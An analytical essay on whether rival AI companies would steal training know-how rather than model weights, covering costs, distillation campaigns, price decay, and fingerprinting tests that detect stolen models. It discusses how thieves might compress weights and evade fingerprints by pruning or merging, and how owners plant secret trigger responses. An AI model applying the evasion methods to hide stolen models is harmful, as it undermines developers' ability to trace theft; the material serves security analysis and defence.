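# Why rival firms would target AI know-how rather than stealing model weights

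## What could a rival take from an AI developer, and why might it leave the weights alone?

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they compete for the same customers and often for the same researchers. A competitor that wanted to catch up by illicit means could target either the finished model or the developer's know-how. The finished model is stored as a file of *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. *Know-how* here means everything a developer knows about making models, whether or not it is written down.

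One argument holds that a rival would do better to take an AI developer's training methods, data practices, plans and people than its model weights, which are where discussions of AI security often start. A rival here is a company that builds or sells competing models and has customers, investors and assets that a court can reach. If such a company sold a stolen model openly, on this argument, the owner would recognise it and sue. Security specialists have not settled on this view, and its parts come from several authors, most of whom were writing about other kinds of thief.

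### How developers make a model, and what the work leaves behind

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that training relatively simple algorithms with more computing power and more data produces systems that are better at cognitive tasks across the board. In practice, a developer collects and cleans a very large body of text and other data, chooses an architecture (the structure of the network before training begins), and runs the data through thousands of chips while a training algorithm adjusts the weights. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Post-training then makes the base model usable, for instance by rewarding it for answers that human raters prefer. Further engineering makes the model fast and cheap enough to sell.

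The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing an AI model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending 5.6 million dollars on computing for the last run of its V3 model, and noted that this excluded earlier research and trial experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares this figure with analysts' estimates that the company had spent well over 500 million dollars on hardware. Amodei similarly contrasted a few million for the model with billions for the research and effort around it. Some of the difference is equipment that a company keeps using, but much of the rest is spent on finding out what works. A competitor who learned the results could skip part of that research.

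So a developer owns a good deal more than a file. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, names product plans, customer data, algorithmic insights and code alongside the weights, and adds that people carry secrets with them when they change employer. For a competitor, the main assets are these:

| Asset | What it consists of | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained model itself | One large file on central servers |
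| Code | Software for training, testing and running models | Repositories and developers' own machines |
| Training recipe | The full set of choices (architecture, data mixture, schedule, reinforcement learning set-up) that turns computing power and data into a given model | Code, internal documents, the memories of the team |
| Data practices | Ways of finding, cleaning and mixing training data | Code, documents, staff |
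| Experiment records | Results of trial runs, failures included | Experimental systems, notes, messages |
| Roadmap | Unpublished plans: what to train, buy, release and abandon, and when | Management papers and meetings |
| Staff | Everything above that people remember, and what nobody wrote down | Wherever the people go |

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without entering the developer's systems, by training its own model on the original's outputs. This is called *distillation*.

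Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a narrower term than know-how, *algorithmic insight*, which they define as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, for example by making them more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. They sort insights by whether they serve pretraining (architectures, training algorithms, methods of curating data), post-training (such as learning from human feedback) or the running of the finished model. The definition covers both an idea and its practical implementation, but excludes raw datasets, computing power, the weights, and machine-learning knowledge that is already public. A company's roadmap also falls outside the definition, though it would presumably interest a rival.

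### One large file, many small secrets

The assets differ most in physical form. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, the predecessor of the 2026 report, put the storage needs of frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow, which makes copying easier to notice or prevent. It also observed that most uses of a model do not require reading the whole file. Staff and customers can query the model through an interface that never hands over the weights. Brundage builds on these two facts to argue that a company can limit the speed of the cables leaving a data centre and still let ordinary traffic through. Size alone protects less than it seems to, because a thief can compress the weights before moving them, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

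A rival may not need access to a developer's computers to take an insight. Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". The experts RAND consulted for its 2026 report said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, so stealing one is more like stealing a file. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a developer cannot count on its most valuable know-how being too large to leak in conversation.

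How easily a secret can be stolen depends as much on how many people have access to it as on its size in bytes. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) includes a calculation by Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report. Suppose a company gives 50 employees full read access to the weights and is 98 percent sure that each of them won't leak the file. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks it is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. Nevo recommends giving fewer people access. That works for weights because so few jobs require reading the file, but it works less well for a training method that engineers must understand to apply. If 200 engineers know the method and the company trusts each of them to the same degree, the chance of no leak falls below 2 percent.

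Some firms do keep small secrets, however. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote about Chinese espionage and compared AI companies with quantitative trading firms. People in quantitative trading had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms manage to keep it. He thought that thousands of people had access to the AI companies' most important secrets, while perhaps only dozens needed the implementation details of any one breakthrough. If he is right, know-how leaks partly because of lax habits, which a company could change.

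### The argument in five premises

Laid out in full, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A rival profits from a model mainly by *open deployment*, that is, by offering it to customers or publishing it, so that outsiders can query or inspect it.
2. If the rival openly deployed a stolen model, the owner would recognise it.
3. Recognition would bring ruinous legal and commercial loss.
4. A rival can use know-how without exposing itself in this way, and can use it again in many future models.
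5. Know-how is easier to obtain than weights.

Therefore a rival that is willing to take something will go after know-how and leave the weights alone.

The case against taking the weights depends on the claims about open deployment, recognition and loss all being true. The most important is that profit comes mainly from open deployment. If a company could gain enough by running a stolen model only on its own premises, outsiders would have nothing to recognise, and the threat of a lawsuit would be much weaker. The claim that know-how is easier to get matters least, because a company that expected ruin from deploying stolen weights would avoid them even if the know-how were just as hard to get.

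The law protects know-how as well as weights, so a rival caught with a stolen method can also end up in court. The argument assumes only that outsiders have less evidence when a rival uses stolen know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include observability among the properties that set an insight's security profile. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace in the finished product, whereas competitors could easily notice and reverse-engineer the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Visible insights are hardly worth stealing once the product is out, so the argument applies best to methods that the product doesn't reveal.

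The argument's premises need different kinds of evidence. Prices and running costs show what open deployment would earn. Experiments with *fingerprints*, properties of a model's weights or outputs that reveal its descent from another model, show whether an owner could prove its case. Statutes and judgments determine the size of the loss, and the record of thefts and lawsuits gives some idea of what competitors and their recruits take. The argument depends most on what a company does with a model in private, which is much harder to observe.

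### Who has argued for which part

Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* comes closest to stating the argument. He says that attackers would earn little by serving a stolen model to the public and would learn little about AI research from the weights alone, which reveal the architecture "but not much else". He makes an exception for a model that had learned from the developer's internal documents, since a thief could get secrets out of it by asking. In a footnote, he adds that the owner could easily identify a stolen copy that someone published or sold access to, for instance by training the model to give a hidden response to a secret passphrase.

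Banerjee describes the post as hastily written, and it does not quite conclude that rivals would prefer know-how to weights. He mostly has states in mind as attackers, with ideological hackers and the model itself as further possibilities. He expects little profit from theft because a country like Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price, but a large American competitor has both. Such a company would have to be deterred by the risk that someone recognizes the stolen model and by the consequences, and Banerjee does not discuss lawsuits. He also sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, which a thief could use secretly in-house. He adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably already taken many of the algorithmic secrets, so in practice a rival may not be choosing strictly between the two.

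Aschenbrenner had made a similar point about China in Situational Awareness in 2024. He judged that the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would not do much for the Chinese government "without the underlying recipe", and that algorithmic secrets needed protection first. He expected this priority to change once models could automate AI research.

RAND's 2026 report is the fullest source for the premises about know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen insight gives a "generative advantage" because its holder can apply it to one model after another, provided that the holder has the computing power, data and engineers to do so. A rival has all of these by definition. The twenty experts consulted for the report judged several routes to be open even to the least capable attackers, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees and deception.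 They ranked the use of human sources as the most serious category of threat. These ratings reflect the experts' judgement of what is feasible rather than a count of thefts. Only six of the 44 routes in the report's catalogue are specific to insights, so the difference in difficulty between stealing insights and stealing weights is one of degree. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not conclude that thieves will prefer know-how, and they say that a developer might reasonably protect its weights more heavily than its insights if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

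### The case for putting the weights first

RAND's 2024 report focuses on the weights instead, because they combine all the costly ingredients of a model in one object: computing power, training data, and the algorithmic improvements used in training. It cited training costs of 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the file needs only the architecture, which is easier to steal and may be inferable from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In an interview, Rodriguez and Harris asked Nevo why he had not started with the code or the algorithms. He answered that the weights let a thief bypass at least hundreds of millions of dollars of spending, and that everything else a thief would need was "small potatoes" by comparison.

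This is a strong case, and rising training costs have made it stronger. But the value of the weights depends on who steals them. Nevo said that he worried most about people using a model "to do something terrible", and for that purpose the weights are nearly everything a thief could want, because the developer can no longer monitor the model's use and further training can remove the safeguards. A terrorist group or a poorly equipped state also gets the benefit of computing power and data that it could not have afforded. A rival already has chips, data and a model of its own. It lacks the methods that make the other company's model better, and the weights contain the results of those methods but no description of them.

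Brundage accepts that algorithmic secrets spread more easily than weights, since a sentence or two can be enough to convey one. He therefore suspects that protecting a large share of them would cost too much, and he would put the main collective effort into guarding the weights of the most capable models. This is compatible with the argument that rivals would target know-how, because a developer may sensibly spend most on protecting its weights, which it can defend, even if some of its likeliest thieves want its secrets.

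Both RAND reports grade potential thieves on the same scale of *operational capacity*, from OC1 to OC5. OC1 is roughly what one amateur could do in several days with up to $1,000, and OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 means ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million and existing attack infrastructure, or an insider who has far less money and skill but starts with access. OC4 means about a hundred people working for a year with $10 million and state resources such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the strongest states, with a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND puts industrial espionage organisations at OC3. A large AI company could easily exceed the OC3 budget, but it would not have the legal protection that a state gives its spies.

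## What would a rival earn by selling access to a stolen model?

AI companies sell access to their models through subscriptions and through an *API*, which lets customers connect their own software to the model and pay by the token. A rival already sells its own model this way, so a stolen one would add only the difference between what the two models earn on the same chips, minus the cost of getting the stolen one to work. That difference depends heavily on timing, because the price of a given level of ability falls quickly and lawful substitutes tend to arrive within months.

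### From a file to a service

A weight file is a collection of *tensors*, which are arrays of numbers, and a thief has to work out how they fit together. In a forum discussion titled *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant said that the file contains at least the size of each tensor and probably a descriptive name, which would let an engineer guess many of the layers. It may not specify the activation function, a simple formula that the network applies between layers, but a thief could try the standard ones and compare test results. Another participant guessed that reconstructing the architecture could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how much of it was new. Engineers had needed a fair amount of work to get Google's Gemma running properly, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation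 to start from. These are guesses by forum members, and the second one also thought the scenario unrealistic, because anyone who could take the weights could probably also take important parts of the code, which would make the architecture a small problem.

The rival also needs serving software, which spreads the model over many chips, handles many customers' requests together and keeps intermediate results in memory to avoid repeating calculations. Any company that sells access to a model has such software, and a stolen model with a conventional design would probably run on it after modest changes. Running the model cheaply is harder. An unusual architecture needs its own optimised code, which the owner may have spent many months tuning. Without that code, the rival's copy could run so slowly that it would lose money at the owner's prices.

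This work increases if the rival uses different chips from the company it stole from. The weights are numbers that aren't tied to any make of chip, but code has to be written for a particular make to run fast. Google, for instance, designs its own AI chips, while many other companies use Nvidia's. Moving a model from one to the other means rewriting the low-level routines that do most of the arithmetic, and sometimes converting the weights to another number format and checking that the model's answers haven't got worse. A rival frontier developer employs people who can do this, so the move would delay a launch but not prevent it.

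Customers also expect a model to search the web, run code and refuse dangerous requests. A rival can attach its own search engine and code runner once it works out the format the stolen model was trained to use to call them. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests, and a rival has its own versions of these too. These tools and safeguards still affect what buyers are comparing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the scores it cites for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol are for deployed systems with fallbacks, so stealing either model's weights would not automatically give a rival the product that earned the score.

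Computing power is the one requirement that good engineers can't do much to reduce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. A rival owns or rents many chips but presumably already has work for all of them, so any chip running the stolen model can't serve the rival's own model or train its next one.

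A rival with both the code and the weights could plausibly launch within weeks, but one with only the weights might need several months if the model had an unusual design. The owner could use that time too. Banerjee expects that a company whose unreleased model appeared on someone else's API would release its own best model and outcompete the thief through economies of scale. A large competitor could keep its prices low for longer than the states he had in mind, but it would still face a seller that knew the model better.

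### How quickly a frozen model loses value

The longer a thief takes to start selling access to a stolen model, the less that access will sell for. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five standard tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Over the past three years, that price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

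Suppose a rival needs six months from theft to launch. At a 13-fold annual decline, the price of a given ability falls in that time by a factor of about 3.6, the square root of 13. An ability that sold for a dollar on the day of the theft would sell for about 28 cents at launch.

The average probably flatters the thief. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after some model first reaches a level, by 66 percent a quarter, and slow to 32 percent a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it. Anyone who steals a frontier model is buying into the steepest part of the curve. Other measurements vary widely: *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test, MATH 500, and only 3.23-fold on another, AIME 2024. The same arithmetic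 gives these results for each rate:

| Yearly fall in price | What the rate describes | Left after three months | Left after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | AIME 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| 4.7-fold | A level that AI reached two years ago | 68% | 46% |
| 13-fold | Average over five benchmarks | 53% | 28% |
| 24.5-fold | MATH 500 | 45% | 20% |
| 75-fold | A level that AI has just reached | 34% | 12% |

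A thief can stop making a profit long before the market price reaches zero, because a stolen model that is never updated stays expensive to run. Suppose a model sells for $10 per million tokens and costs $4 to run. If prices fall at the average rate, equivalent work sells for about $2.80 after six months, and the thief loses money on every request unless it has cut its running cost by at least 30 percent. Some of the general fall in price comes from newer models that reach the old score with less computation, and the thief can't get that saving by improving its serving software.

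These figures rely on benchmarks, which Roodman and Bye warn are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Many customers don't look for the lowest price at a fixed score. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people, including its writer, still pay for the most intelligent model available even though open models have improved. For these customers, a model keeps most of its appeal until a better one comes out.

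*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 set a new mark in early June 2026, Fable 5.1 passed it at the start of September, and Fable 5.2 was leading by 3 December. A rival that stole Fable 5 on its release day and began selling access six months later would have been competing with two of its successors.

A rival could keep training the stolen model, but it would be using its own methods, and if those were as good as the owner's, it would have had less reason to steal. The owner's model may also improve through use. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) raises the possibility that closed developers will apply reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, directly to user feedback. The stolen copy would lack anything the owner's model learned after the theft.

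### What customers can get for free

*Open-weight* models, whose developers have published the weights for download, limit what a stolen model can earn. Anyone may run them, subject to the licence, so a company that wants another model to sell can host an open-weight model instead of stealing one.

Raschka measured how far these models trail the best proprietary ones. For each major open release, he counted the days between a publicly available proprietary model first matching or beating its score on a common index and the release of its weights. The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led open models on 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since a proprietary model first reached its score of 337, and Fable 5.2 scored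 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Fable 5 was the first proprietary model to reach Ergo's level, so the imaginary thief of June would also have launched when customers could download a model of about the same standard for free.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. The difference in score was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model towards public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be closer to the lag a customer would notice on work unfamiliar to the model.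 The measurements suggest that a buyer waits two to ten months for a free equivalent, and that three or four months is typical on general tests.

The thief has to subtract its own preparation time from that wait. If it needed two months, it would have had four days to sell access before Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model stolen on release day. It would have had two months by Epoch AI's average, and six to eight months by the private benchmarks. Banerjee reasons similarly about selling the weights themselves. He thinks another state might pay over $100 million for frontier weights, but doubts they are worth much if open models are only a couple of months behind.

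Even a short lead can be worth a lot of money. Mozilla reports that in September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60 percent as much, which means the leader charged about two-thirds more. Suppose a rival's chips bring in $1 billion a quarter at the open model's prices. At the leader's prices they would bring in nearly $1.7 billion, if the stolen model cost no more to run and customers switched immediately. Both assumptions are generous, and most rivals have their own models, which already command some premium. Still, a large company could plausibly earn hundreds of millions of dollars more in a good quarter.

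A rival could earn real money by selling access to a stolen model, but only for a short time, so the premise that it profits mainly from open deployment has only partial support. The earnings may be too little for a company to risk its whole business. But the less a rival can earn this way, the more of the model's value must lie in private uses, such as using it to train the rival's own models.

### Copying a model through its own API

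Distillation gives a rival some of the same abilities without a break-in. Suppose a company wants its model to match another model's programming skill. It opens accounts, writes many thousands of programming tasks and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. It saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them, and discards bad ones, such as code that fails its tests. It then trains its own model, the student, on the remaining tasks and answers, adjusting the weights to make the student more likely to produce the teacher's words. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and reinforcement learning then trains the student to produce answers that get higher grades.

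The best-documented cases come from Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions |
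| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, using and coordinating tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic says the companies went through resellers, which spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced each account it banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training data for a reasoning model. Anthropic used IP addresses and request metadata to attribute the campaigns to the companies, and says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers.

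When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that distils can switch to a better teacher as soon as one is available, whereas a stolen copy of a model would not include later improvements.

OpenAI made similar allegations that month. In a letter to members of a House committee, quoted by Defense One (2026), it described continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil models from OpenAI and other American developers "through new, obfuscated methods". On 23 April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the memorandum said the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems"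 by foreign entities based principally in China. The memorandum named no companies. It promised to share information with American developers and to explore ways of holding the foreign actors accountable.

American officials made the same charge about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amount to a double standard, because many American companies have distilled Chinese models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the reply as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the debate has so far relied on disclosures by the companies that say they were targeted, and that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one laboratory's work.

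It is also unclear how good the copies are. Distillation should work best for skills that are fully visible in the answers, which fits the campaigns' concentration on coding and tool use. It should work badly for anything the prompts don't cover or the developer hides, such as a model's full reasoning. A weak student model also can't learn everything from a strong teacher model's answers. According to ASIS International, Kratsios wrote that distillation could let foreign actors release much cheaper products that seem to match the originals on certain tests. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* paraphrases him as saying that the copies do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities. The longer lag on private benchmarks fits this claim, though tuning towards public tests would produce the same pattern without any distillation. Safeguards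 probably transfer badly too, and Anthropic considers illicitly distilled models unlikely to retain them.

Distillation is a less serious legal matter than stealing a file. Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It objects that the three companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Breaking terms of service is primarily a breach of contract, and the owner's easiest remedy is to close the account. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where such conduct ends and standard industry practice begins.

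The government has been slow to add penalties. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of companies behind such campaigns and authorise sanctions against them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the United States had still not put Chinese open-weight developers on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named there. The companies Anthropic had publicly identified eight months earlier had therefore avoided that penalty. An American company caught running thousands of false accounts would be much easier to sue, so this record is better evidence about firms abroad than about rivals in the sense used here.

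Distillation may be getting harder. Zhou reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began to prevent users from modifying a conversation's history, which makes it harder for them to extract its models' reasoning. In November The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) said that tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with new American limits on the use of overseas data centres, were delaying releases such as GLM-5.5 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The effects of the blocks and the limits are hard to separate. Only nine days earlier, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) had described Chinese use of distillation as broadening. If the blocks work, a company that relied on distillation will lose its cheapest substitute for the weights, and the weights will be worth more to it.

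### Models with no substitute

The case for low earnings is much weaker for a model that nobody outside the company can use. A rival can't distil a model that has no API, and the published figures for how far open models lag don't cover unreleased models. Raschka points out that developers may have had private models that reached the scores he tracks before the public ones did. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months and open models match it three months after its release, someone who steals it at the start has nine months before a free equivalent exists. The price would not have begun to fall either, so the thief could charge the premium that Roodman and Bye think a new level of performance briefly earns.

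Banerjee makes an exception for such a model too, if it offers the best performance available for its price, but he expects the owner to respond by releasing its own version. That would end the thief's monopoly. The owner might be ready to sell quickly, since it already has the serving software and knows how the model behaves. An owner that had held the model back because it was dangerous or too expensive to offer widely would find it harder to respond.

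Released models can also keep their value where the leader is unusually far ahead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate from October 2026 that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, and another of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla found that open and closed models could both do tasks that would take up to about eight hours, but that open models reached the 8-to-12-hour range about four months later. A customer with longer tasks or specialised security work has fewer alternatives and would pay more. A thief would therefore earn the most from a model that stands out most from everything else on sale, but a company that suddenly offered one would have to explain where it came from.

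## Would a stolen model be recognised?

If a rival sells access to a stolen model, the owner can open an account and query it. If the rival publishes the weights, the owner can download them and compare them with its own. Researchers have developed tests for both situations, and an owner can also mark its model before anyone steals it. Tests that inspect the weights are much more reliable than those that rely on the model's answers, but the owner can't inspect the weights if the rival only sells access.

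A rival would probably alter a stolen model before launching it, if only to change its name and manner. It could *fine-tune* the model, training it further on new examples. It might also *prune* the model, removing parts of the network so that it needs less computing power, or *merge* it, combining its weights with those of other models. A useful test has to recognise the model after these changes. Distillation is a different problem because the student model doesn't contain the teacher's weights.

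### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random numbers. Each layer of the network contains thousands of small computing units, and their order is arbitrary, because shuffling the units along with their connections leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same. So when two companies train their models separately, there is no reason for unit 57 in one model to resemble unit 57 in the other. Fine-tuning changes the numbers but leaves the units in their places. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) turns this observation into a statistical test.

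In the simplest version, an investigator shuffles the units of one model 99 times and measures how closely each shuffled copy resembles the other model. If k of the shuffled copies resemble it at least as closely as the unshuffled original does, the p-value is (1 + k)/100. If the models are unrelated, the original order is as arbitrary as any shuffled one, so k could be anything from 0 to 99. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, the original order should fit better than any shuffled one, making k 0 and the p-value 0.01, the lowest that 99 shuffles can give.

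To get lower p-values without endless shuffling, Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in a layer with its closest counterpart in the other model. They then use Spearman's rank correlation to check whether the counterparts sit in the same positions:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer, and d is the difference between a unit's position in one model and its counterpart's position in the other. If every unit has the same position as its counterpart, every d is zero and r is 1. If the models are unrelated, the counterparts' positions are scattered and r is close to 0. A standard formula converts r into a p-value for each layer, and another combines the p-values across layers.

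The p-value is the probability of finding at least this much agreement between models that began from independent random numbers. A very low value is very strong evidence against separate origins, but it doesn't give the probability that the rival is innocent or show who copied whom. Zhu and colleagues note that their tests can't tell whether one model was derived from the other or both came from a common ancestor, so an owner would also need dated records of its own training.

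The researchers tried the tests on 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama-7B, which make 210 pairs. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs. In the published comparisons with Llama 2, they were below 10^-307 for related models and between 0.16 and 0.88 for unrelated ones. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5 percent of the number used to train Llama 2 originally.

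Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data, changing only the random starting numbers and the order of the data. The tests correctly classified them as unrelated. A rival that stole a complete training recipe and ran it from scratch would therefore escape detection by these tests, as would one that distilled the owner's model into its own network. The tests can expose stolen weights but not stolen know-how, which supports the premise that know-how is safer to use.

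A thief who rearranged the network's internals could defeat the basic test. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a sturdier one, which compares two sets of connections that would presumably have to move together in any rearrangement that didn't harm the model. Unlike the basic test, it doesn't yield an exact p-value, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be, and its results on every related pair were almost zero. It still worked after the researchers retrained parts of a model's layers from scratch, one layer at a time. The researchers also used it to identify which layers Meta had kept when it pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

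Other research groups compare different properties of the weights. Several have used a benchmark called LeaFBench, which *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes as 149 models built on seven base models by fine-tuning, merging, distillation and other methods. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, used it to compare their own test, MDIR, with four others. The last column gives the share of related pairs that each test found when its threshold let through 1 percent of unrelated pairs:

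| Test | What it compares | Related pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The adjustments that training would make to the weights | 37.4% |
| REEF | Internal activity when both models read the same text | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Products of certain weight matrices | 94.3% |
| PDF | The spread of the attention weights, layer by layer | 99.2% |
| MDIR | The alignment of the numbers that represent each token, then of other matrices | 100% |

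*AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) also reports a perfect score on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, using a test that takes under 30 seconds on a single Nvidia 3090 graphics card. An owner with a suspect file would have the computing power to run all of these tests.

The perfect scores come from researchers testing their own methods, mostly on models whose makers had no reason to hide the models' origins. HuRef did well on LeaFBench, but *SELF* (2025) reports that HuRef missed some heavily fine-tuned relatives of Llama 2-7B. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that aggressive pruning made weight-based fingerprints of this type fail, though a measure based on the model's attention patterns gave similarity scores of at least 0.9879 for every pruned copy. Zhang and Goldstein concede that some combinations of deliberate changes might escape detection by MDIR. An owner could reduce that risk by using several tests,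 since a change that hides one property of the weights may leave another intact.

### Questioning the model from outside

A rival that sells access to a stolen model exposes only the model's answers. The owner can prepare for this by training the model to give odd replies to a few secret prompts, like the hidden passphrase that Banerjee suggested. This fingerprint has to be part of the weights. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who holds the whole model can easily find and delete separate software that checks for permission.

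*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) compares two earlier ways of planting such triggers. The first uses eight prompts of random characters that all have the same secret answer, which is also a random string. One correct answer counts as a match, because an unrelated model would practically never produce that string. The second uses 1,024 ordinary-looking questions with slightly wrong answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany. Any model might give one of these answers by accident, so the owner must count how many match.

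Suppose an owner has planted 20 triggers, and an unrelated model has a 1 percent chance of giving the secret response to each. If the responses are independent, the probability of exactly k matches is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20−k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k triggers out of 20. For k = 10 there are 184,756 ways, and the probability is about 1.7 × 10^-15. Adding the cases with more than 10 matches hardly changes it.

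| Matches out of 20 | Chance that an unrelated model gives at least this many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1 in 730,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 590 trillion |

The owner therefore doesn't need all its triggers to survive the rival's fine-tuning. If half were erased, the other half would still identify the model beyond reasonable doubt. Even five matches would be convincing. If the owner tested 1,000 unrelated services and required five matches, the chance of any false alarm would be only about 0.1 percent.

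The calculation depends heavily on the triggers being independent. If all 20 relied on the same quirk, such as answering in the language of the country in question, a model with that quirk might match on every one. In the extreme case, the chance of 10 matches would be 1 percent, the same as the chance of one. The owner should choose triggers that have nothing in common and test them beforehand on many unrelated models to see how often each trigger produces a match by chance.

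Triggers are less durable than the patterns that weight tests detect. *EverTracer* (2025) warns that merging can erase planted fingerprints while giving the thief a more versatile model. It also tested pruning, assuming that a thief would accept a moderate loss of performance to remove the evidence. HashChain, an earlier method of planting triggers, held up fairly consistently when the researchers removed 5 to 20 percent of the network. *CTCC* (2025) tested its own planted fingerprints by fine-tuning the marked models on three public datasets of about 6,000, 15,000 and 52,000 examples. A frontier developer could train a stolen model on far more data, so these experiments don't show that triggers would survive a serious effort to turn it into a new product.

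The rival could also watch for suspicious prompts, such as a string of random characters, which looks odd among customers' questions. Ordinary-looking triggers are harder to spot. But once the owner has revealed a trigger as evidence, other thieves can block it, so it makes sense for an owner to keep some in reserve.

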